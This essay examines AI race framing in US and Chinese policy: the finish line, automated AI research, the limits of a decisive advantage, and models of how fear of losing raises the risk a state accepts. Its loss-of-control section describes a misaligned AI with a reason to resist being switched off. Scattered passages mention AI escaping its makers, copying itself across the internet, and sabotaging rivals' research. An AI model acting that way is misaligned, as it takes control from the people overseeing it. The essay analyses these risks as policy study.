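# AI race framing in national policy: how the pursuit of superintelligence can lead states to accept more risk

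## What it means to call AI development a race

The "AI race" is the idea that states, above all the United States and China, are competing to be the first to reach some decisive level of artificial intelligence. Politicians and military planners have talked this way since about 2017, and American officials now use the idea in arguments about regulation, exports and defence. *America's AI Action Plan*, the federal strategy the White House released in July 2025, opens with the words "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states with a finish line, one winner and a penalty for caution. People can accept some parts of that description and reject others, and the policy that follows depends a good deal on which parts they accept.

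### What lies at the supposed finish line

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it is already here. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about what "AGI" means.

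Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap to the one between people and fieldmice.

Since September 2026, a White House executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order uses the definition of AI in existing law, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. An official who announces that America leads in Super Intelligence is therefore making a claim about AI in general, not about machines that outthink people. Spelling is a rough guide to which sense a writer intends, because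 the industry usually writes "superintelligence" and the order uses "Super Intelligence".

Automated AI research means AI systems doing all or most of the work of improving AI systems. If each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next, a rapid rise in capability could follow, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in coding agents' engineering work. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

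Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems. It could happen even if the systems were neither malicious nor conscious. Developers train AI partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for behaving as they want. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training, so developers may not know which goal a system has acquired. A system with a slightly wrong goal and abilities far beyond ours might consume resources that people need. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because being switched off would make almost any goal harder to achieve. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that this danger is large or that it does not exist.

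### Competing, racing, and talking about a race

Countries compete in most technologies without racing. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that American automobile policy does not aim to beat China in a "car race", even though better cars might indirectly lead to better tanks. In ordinary competition, second place is still worth having, and a country that slows down for a year can speed up again the next.

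A race in the strict sense requires particular incentives. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a well-known model of one, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* sets out its two conditions: the first team to develop the technology takes a disproportionate share of the benefits, and each team can go faster by relaxing its safety precautions. Both conditions matter, because teams that would share the benefits anyway have little reason to relax their precautions, and teams that cannot gain speed that way will just work hard, however badly they want to be first.

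People can also race where these incentives are missing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fiercely in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but without the incentives of a chess tournament. Grace grants that AI developers are going as fast as they can, but she doubts whether going fast serves even their own selfish interests.

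Much of the theoretical dispute is about this incentive structure. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing as one that assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and rejects that assumption. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also rejects it, and instead describes a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. The difference matters in practice because a government's expectations about its rival can determine whether it races in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Race framing is one way a government can come to expect its rival to race.

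Speakers easily switch between calling AI development a competition and calling it a race. On the day the Action Plan came out, CIO Dive quoted David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, as describing "a global competition now to lead in artificial intelligence" and, in the same sentence, wanting the United States "to win that race". In a 2019 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Cambridge researcher Heather Roff argued that competition in research, adoption and deployment across whole economies is not really an arms race, and that it may be dangerous to treat it as one.

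In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) focused on the distinction between race rhetoric and an actual race. The paper shared the best-paper award at that year's AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, and later critics of race framing still build on it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the dangers of both the narrative and a real race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. They thought the narrative had some basis in fact, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China had announced ambitions for global leadership. They also asked what researchers could do about the risks, and whether describing the rush to build powerful AI in other ways might encourage collaboration.

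Both sets of dangers lead to less caution, but they need different remedies. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a race makes technical precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". A government that has misjudged its rival needs better information, and perhaps a better metaphor than a race. If two governments have a real incentive to get ahead of each other, changing the vocabulary will not be enough, and they will need an agreement that each can check.

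Talking about a race can also help create one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a set of Cambridge essays whose contributors argue that the race frame is powerful more because it can become self-fulfilling than because it is accurate. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, the other responds in kind, and each round of spending is then taken as proof that the contest was real. This account is plausible and familiar from the study of arms races, but it describes what race talk could do and does not by itself establish how much of today's investment the talk has caused.

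In 2018, discussion of an AI race was mainly about economic and military power. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) cites Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China's goal, set the same year, of leading by 2030. AGI became central to the discussion after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the Biden administration then grew concerned that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to reach it lasting dominance. By 2024, a congressional commission was calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

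### Four claims inside the frame

Race framing bundles together four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

1. There is a finish line.
2. The first state to reach it wins lastingly.
3. The rival is running for it.
4. Caution costs position.

The Action Plan compares AI development to the space race to support the idea of a finish line. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, thinks the comparison fails because reaching orbit and landing on the Moon were clear milestones, while AI develops continuously and AGI may turn out to be a gradual realisation. Arbel and Tokson go further and see nothing that would count as winning a military AI race, short of conquering China or permanently disabling its AI research. That seems right for most of AI, but a threshold can matter without being sharp. If AI systems start doing AI research without people, that will be important even if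 nobody can say exactly when it began.

Finishing first does not guarantee a lasting lead. The United States built the atomic bomb first and lost its monopoly within four years. A commentator for the Australian Lowy Institute expects Chinese laboratories to follow just as closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson give the recent example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later.

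Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody can copy from a paper. They also allow that a lead in software might last in one way. An AI system that improves itself could compound its advantage until it became a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others, though they doubt that the returns from self-improvement would be steep enough.

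Whether a rival is racing depends on its intentions, and in China the state's intentions may differ from those of companies. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in China's AI+ Initiative, the national plan for spreading AI through the economy, although the heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues also see little public sign that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, but they add that it may feel compelled to start if it concludes that the United States is doing so.

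Arguments over regulation rest mostly on the belief that caution makes a country fall behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* calls the result "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Many opponents of racing also believe that caution slows development. Rendall and colleagues hold that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Their warning depends on this, because nobody would have a reason to skimp on safety if it took no extra time or effort. But Cruz was talking about rules, while Rendall and colleagues are talking about safety work. A badly drafted rule can slow a company down without making anything safer, and some safety work makes a product better, since customers also care about reliability,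 as Arbel and Tokson point out.

California's SB 1047 shows why each claim matters. The bill, which the state considered in 2024, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, a campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Suppose the tests would have delayed each model by a month. If all four claims are true, that month might give China permanent dominance, and few ordinary benefits could justify the delay.

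If AI development has no finish line, the month's delay means some lost sales and progress, which a company can make up later. If there is a finish line but no lasting victory, China might arrive first and have an advantage until American laboratories caught up. If China is not racing, the delay does not give it a victory. And caution may require no sacrifice at all, perhaps because the tests can run alongside work that the companies do anyway. In any of these cases, legislators would weigh the costs and benefits of SB 1047 as they would for rules on drugs or cars, and they might still reject it.

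### Markets, armies and superintelligence

The four claims are hard to assess in general because "the race" can mean any of several contests. One is for market share. Sacks, quoted in Transformer, defined winning as when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling American chips in China can count as progress. If the race is to build AGI, the same sale helps China get there. This is roughly why officials under Biden tried to block such sales, while several of Trump's advisers, who doubt that AGI is near, have favoured exporting widely. Both camps talk about beating China. The loser of a race for market share sells less and has less say over technical standards, which is a real but bearable loss.

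Military AI is a different contest, in which winning means having stronger forces than the rival for the time being. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, has said that "speed wins" in it and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and the ones its makers intended). Such a race could end in disaster for both sides, since AI may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and lead each government to misjudge the other's strength, and a nuclear war would also devastate the state that was ahead. But that disaster would come through war, and a state that gets ahead and stays at peace has what it wanted.

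*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023)* identifies a common pattern in corporate and military races: taking part may serve each participant's short-term interests and still leave everyone worse off. Superintelligence adds a further problem because winning can itself be the catastrophe. A state that builds superintelligence first and then loses control of it gains no dominance. Its rivals and the countries that never took part suffer the same fate, because borders would not contain a system able to copy itself across the internet. Arbel and Tokson call this "a race toward a brick wall".

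An AI system capable enough to overcome a rival's armed forces and intelligence services would probably also be able to escape the control of the people who built it. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. Anyone who believes the technology will be too weak to escape its makers' control has reason to doubt that it will deliver lasting dominance.

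The argument has a gap, because a superintelligent system could in principle be both powerful and obedient. If developers learn to align superintelligence reliably, the winner would keep control of the system and gain the advantage it brings, and the contest would be a military race with unusually high stakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead was the best way to secure time for that alignment work. The dispute therefore depends largely on how likely loss of control is and whether racing makes it more likely. A state would normally rather come first than second in a contest for customers or weapons, but if loss of control is likely enough, it could do better to come second to a careful rival in a race to superintelligence than to come first with a system it cannot control.

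## Why a lead in automated AI research is thought to be decisive

Most technological leads are temporary, as the histories of the atomic bomb and OpenAI's o1 suggest. People who expect a lead in AI to last are usually thinking of automated AI research. They expect the first laboratory to automate its research to move faster than the others and build more capable systems, which would then speed up the next round of research. The leader or its government would turn that capability into military, cyber and economic power before anyone else could match it.

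A lead in automated AI research is thought to give a country a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* takes its definition of that term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". A country could have the world's largest economy and its best army and still fall far short of that standard. Someone can therefore believe that AI will greatly speed up AI research but doubt that the leader will dominate other countries.

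### When research speeds itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. This is a reason to expect continued progress, but not necessarily fast progress, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the mathematics. In the model that most recent papers use, A stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do. It grows according to

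dA/dt = k × A^r

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly better AI feeds back into research. If r equals 1, A doubles at regular intervals. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time.

The value of r depends on two parameters, λ and β. Doubling the number of researchers working at the same time multiplies output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, r equals 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the extra research labour from better AI then more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

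Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 10 and 8, and the equation reaches infinity in a little over five years. If the two values are swapped, the first three doublings take 12, 15 and 18 months.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, and he argues that it would not, because improvements come in steps. A laboratory has to design and train each new system before that system can contribute anything. He calls the length of each step the generation time. Unless it shrinks towards zero, the runaway curve is impossible, however large each improvement is. He finds it plausible that growth would instead go through phases: a human-paced start, acceleration as AI takes over the work, steady but much faster growth once the research is fully automated, and finally a plateau.

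The plateau could come well before the theoretical limits of intelligence. Chips, training data or the basic design of neural networks might limit progress first. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord notes that performance may level off in areas where computers can't do this.

Chips can be part of the feedback too. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguish an explosion in software alone from one that also includes better chip designs, and from a "full-stack" explosion that includes chip production as well. The kinds that involve hardware would start more gradually. Davidson and his co-authors expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company by default, while a full-stack explosion would involve many countries and industries. The fear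 that one laboratory could suddenly pull away from everyone else is therefore mainly about software.

### How much AI research is already automated

The best outside measurement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

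The estimate is uncertain. METR's central figure for the speed-up was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers.

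*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

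These figures measure different things, and much of the extra activity does not turn into extra progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but METR estimates that overall progress has only about doubled. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect real automation either. It proposes tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time and how much of a laboratory's research budget goes on capital rather than labour.

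Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If the growth in computing power doesn't speed up, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labour is needed. Cotra settles on roughly ten times the labour, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff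 informally report.

This alarms Cotra because a tenfold gain in labour that keeps compounding could lead to superintelligence within a year. But if the calculation is right, progress is also strongly constrained, since Anthropic's researchers are working about ten times as fast while its models are improving only about twice as fast. The shortage of computing power for experiments could become more severe as AI labour becomes plentiful. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Lorica's summary does not give the reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

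The work that people keep also limits how much AI can speed up research. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process can go at most ten times as fast. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, each further task that a company hands over therefore brings a larger speed-up than the last, so a company in a hurry has a growing incentive to hand over the remaining decisions.

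None of this establishes that λ is greater than β. Replacing scarce human researchers with a large supply of AI labour would produce a burst of progress even if the feedback later faded. Ord argues that once we allow for more varied patterns of growth, we cannot tell from returns over any finite period whether a process will explode. The evidence supports the claim that AI now speeds up AI research substantially, at least at one leading company, but it doesn't yet show how long the acceleration will last.

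### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, with one of them six months ahead. At a certain point on that path AI can take over the research, and from then on a laboratory moves at five times the ordinary pace. The leader gets there six months before its rival. (Six months is only an illustration, since estimates of the actual American lead over China vary.)

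The table gives each side's position in months of ordinary progress, counting from the point where automation begins. The calendar lead is how long ago the leader was at the rival's current position.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's position | Rival's position | Capability gap | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 15 | −3 | 18 | 6 months |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 6 months |
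| 12 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 6 months |

For six months the leader moves at the higher speed while the rival still moves at the old one. The gap grows from 6 to 30 months of ordinary progress, then stays there once the rival reaches the same speed. If the efficiency of AI software ordinarily doubles every six months, the leader's software goes from twice as efficient as its rival's to 32 times as efficient. Ord gives this widening gap as one reason automated research would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

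If the leader now pauses for a month, the rival gains five months of ordinary progress and the gap shrinks from 30 months to 25. Before automation, the same pause would have shrunk the gap by only one month. In calendar time, the pause takes one month off a six-month lead in either case. A government that cares about how much better its systems are will therefore lose five times as much by pausing as it would have before automation, but the loss is unchanged if it cares about how soon the rival will reach a particular capability.

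If each side's speed depended only on its own level of capability, a rival six months behind would stay six months behind, because it would be repeating the leader's path. If progress kept accelerating, the gap in capability could still become enormous.

The calendar lead grows only if the rival moves more slowly at a given level of capability than the leader did at that level. Having fewer chips could slow the rival in this way, and export controls on chips are partly an attempt to do this. The leader could also slow the rival by spending its AI earnings on buying up scarce equipment, or by using its AI systems to sabotage the rival's research. Suppose the rival reaches only three times the ordinary pace after automating. A year later, the calendar lead is nearly eleven months and the capability gap is 54 months of ordinary progress.

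Copying narrows the lead, because it lets a rival make the same progress faster than the leader did. A rival that stole the leader's latest model could close the whole gap in a day, although it would still need enough chips to use the model. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models are stored in the networked data centres of private companies, which are easier targets than classified nuclear facilities. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

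This is a strong objection to the idea of a lasting lead, but it applies less to systems that a company never releases. A company that keeps its best model for its own research gives outsiders no answers to copy. It would have to rely on its security to keep spies out, and would give up the revenue from selling the model.

Arbel and Tokson also expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves, unless the returns from self-improvement are exponential. The exception matters because in the example, where automated research runs at a constant five times the ordinary pace, the rival's automation stops the capability gap from growing but does not close it. The gap closes only if the leader slows down first, for instance because both sides eventually reach the same limit, the rival six months after the leader. Arbel and Tokson think that hardware, industrial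 capacity and electricity will be the ultimate bottlenecks, and that America's competitors may have advantages in some of these.

### Turning capability into power

If the calendar lead does not grow, the leader has about six months to do things its rival cannot yet do. Whether that is enough to be decisive depends on how quickly the leader can turn capability into power.

People who think a lead in automated AI research could be decisive expect research of every kind to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and lists new weapons of mass destruction among the consequences. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the participants in a 2023 survey of AI experts saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times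 faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *Against racing to AGI* describes the next step in the argument, in which AI that can do most jobs makes a country much richer and more technologically advanced, and the country uses those advantages to build superior armed forces.

New ideas take time to use, however. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) argues that AI will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. The political scientist James Fearon gives a military example in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Even if an AI system had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, a country would still need factories, production processes and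 thousands of decisions about how its forces should use the drones. If that took two years, a rival six months behind in AI would have the same idea long before the leader's drones were in service.

The delay would be shorter if AI also sped up manufacturing, and some kinds of power involve almost no delay. A state can use a new way of breaking into computer networks almost as soon as an AI system finds it, so a short lead is most useful in cyber operations. Fearon accepts that if only one side could disable its enemy's command networks, this could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while.

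An economic lead may be harder to keep. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products show few of the network effects that help a first mover keep a market. People join a social network because others are already on it, but a company can switch to a cheaper AI model without persuading anyone else to switch. The rankings of the leading laboratories change from month to month, and less capable models can compete on price. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides.

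Their evidence comes from a market in which several companies sell models of similar quality, so it is less informative about a company whose best system is 30 months of ordinary progress ahead and is being used to build the next one. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that, once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". AI companies have an obvious interest in telling investors and governments this, but the claim is about research, so customers' willingness to switch between chatbots does not refute it.

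Even overwhelming economic and technological superiority might not allow one nuclear power to dominate another. Fearon builds on Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States and China, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, a country that AI had made many times richer still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

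To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or build an almost perfect defence. A surprise attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, against an enemy free to add decoys. Missile defence faces similar problems, and a determined enemy could also smuggle a bomb into the country. Fearon points out that no level of intelligence can remove all uncertainty. If a general chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI system can know the route in advance.

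He concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring the kind of sudden military advantage that could justify panic or a reckless arms race. His argument is persuasive against the idea that a lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. It is also persuasive against scenarios that assume AI will have whatever ability they require, because each proposed superweapon has to overcome specific and often cheap countermeasures.

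The argument has limits, some of which Fearon acknowledges. He has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he considers that kind of mind control fanciful. The countermeasures also take time, and a state 30 months behind in capability might not recognise which ones it needs. He offers no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims, which the threat of retaliation against cities might not deter.

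Nuclear weapons also deter threats to a state's survival much better than threats to its lesser interests, and most countries have none. Fearon thinks the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might be able to seize disputed territory. One of his examples is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI-improved targeting helps disable American forces in the opening stages. That would be a severe defeat for the United States, but it would leave China far from world domination.

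## How the fear of losing raises the risk a state will accept

The worse a government thinks it would be to lose a race, the more danger it will accept to win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in a future AI race could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A government can come to accept a risk that large by ordinary reasoning about harms and benefits, even though it sounds mad. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rather keep the risk near the threshold of the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of its igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million.

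### Calculating the tolerated risk

Score each outcome from the government's own point of view. A catastrophe scores 0, the state's own victory scores 100, and its rival's victory scores L, which lies somewhere in between. Assume that racing brings victory unless it ends in catastrophe, and call the probability of catastrophe p. Assume also that holding back hands the rival a safe victory. Racing is then worth (1 − p) × 100 and holding back is worth L, so the state races if

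p < 1 − L/100

The right-hand side is the tolerated risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a state still prefers racing to holding back.

Suppose a government rates outcomes on a scale where catastrophe is 0, winning the race is 100, and losing to a rival is L. A government that regards a rival's victory as disappointing but bearable might set L at 90, and it would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 10%. A government that expects subjugation might set L at 10, and it would race at any risk below 90%. If the two agreed on every technical question and their scientists all put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, the first would hold back and the second would race.

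The figure for p should cover every catastrophe that racing might cause, not only loss of control. Katzke and Futerman point out that if superintelligence were expected to give a state a decisive military advantage, a rival would have reason to attack that state's data centres before the project was finished, even at some risk of nuclear war.

The rival's project may be dangerous too. If it has a probability q of ending in catastrophe, holding back is worth only (1 − q) × L, and the tolerated risk becomes 1 − (1 − q) × L/100. For a fairly relaxed government, with L at 90, a q of 10% lowers the value of holding back to 81 and nearly doubles the tolerated risk, from 10% to 19%. When L is 10, the same q raises the tolerated risk only from 90% to 91%, because that government already saw little to lose by racing.

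These figures all make racing look better than it is, because a state that races can still lose. Rendall and colleagues put being overtaken first among the dangers of an AI race. Suppose the rival would build safely if the state did not race, but would otherwise race too, with an even chance of winning and the same risk p. Racing is then worth (1 − p) × (100 + L)/2. The relaxed government (L = 90) now tolerates a risk of about 5%, half the earlier figure, while the frightened one (L = 10) tolerates about 82%, only slightly less than before.

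### What an agreement would change

So far the government has had to choose between racing and losing. A verifiable agreement that neither side will build the dangerous system gives it a third option. If the government values the present situation at 90, it will break the agreement only if (1 − p) × 100 is more than 90. It will then accept a risk of up to 10%, however much it fears its rival.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point by comparing victory and catastrophe with the present situation. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, an agreement not to build superintelligence can hold once the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good. It does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

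That is true only if each side trusts the other to comply. Suppose the government with L at 10 thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will keep the agreement, and expects the rival to win if it cheats. Restraint is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10, or 74, and the tolerated risk goes back up to 26%. If the government thinks the chance of compliance is only 50%, the tolerated risk rises to 50%. Inspections reduce the tolerated risk by raising this confidence, which is why the fear of losing makes them more valuable.

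| What holding back leads to | Tolerated risk if L = 90 | Tolerated risk if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival wins safely | 10% | 90% |
| The rival wins, with a 10% risk of catastrophe | 19% | 91% |
| Both develop safely, with even odds of winning | 5% | 45% |
| Neither builds the system, and the rival is sure to comply | 10% | 10% |
| Neither builds the system, with an 80% chance that the rival complies | 10% | 26% |

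The risk a state will accept also depends on the terms of the agreement. If both sides only promise to compete more carefully, a frightened government could still lose, so it would still accept a 45% risk. An agreement to share the benefits would lower the risk it accepts, because coming second would be worth more.

Race framing can change nearly every number in this calculation except p, the danger of the technology. Talk of domination lowers L. Describing the rival as reckless raises q, and describing it as determined to win lowers the chance that it would honour an agreement. If officials conclude that no agreement is possible, they are again left to choose between racing and losing. None of this requires new evidence about p, but an actual race probably raises p because hurried developers take less care. A government may therefore accept more risk while the risk is growing.

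Tolerating a high risk can be rational. If a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a catastrophe, a government should be willing to run large risks to prevent it. But L, the value of losing the race, is then the number that most needs evidence. If Fearon is right that a rival with better AI could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed country, L is much higher for the United States and China than talk of world domination implies.

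### How competitors choose their level of safety

The calculation treats p as fixed, but developers partly choose it by deciding how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The winner is the team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

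A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team rates a rival's success than its own. On the scale used above, a rival's success is worth L = 100 × (1 − e), so e = 1 − L/100, which is also the tolerated risk in the simplest version of the calculation. An L of 90 means an enmity of 0.1, and an L of 10 means an enmity of 0.9.

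The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the reasoning is short. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where s is the safety level that all the teams share. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

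s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It increases with μ because, when skill varies widely, skimping on precautions makes less difference to who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. For that case, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

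| Teams | L | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 5 | 90 | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.9 | 78% | 82% | 81% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take fewer precautions, because that is its only way to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how close the two best teams are. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by more than the gap between their capabilities. The leader can be careful up to the point where that risk would become worthwhile for the runner-up, which is a safety level equal to the gap divided by the enmity between the teams. A lead of 0.1 allows complete safety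 when enmity is 0.1, but a safety level of only 0.11 when enmity is 0.9.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The model shows how competition erodes precautions even when nobody wants a disaster, but it leaves out most of what diplomacy could do. The teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to each other's restraint, and no team can decide that nobody should build the AI yet. The model also caps enmity at 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's success.

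### When mutual restraint can hold

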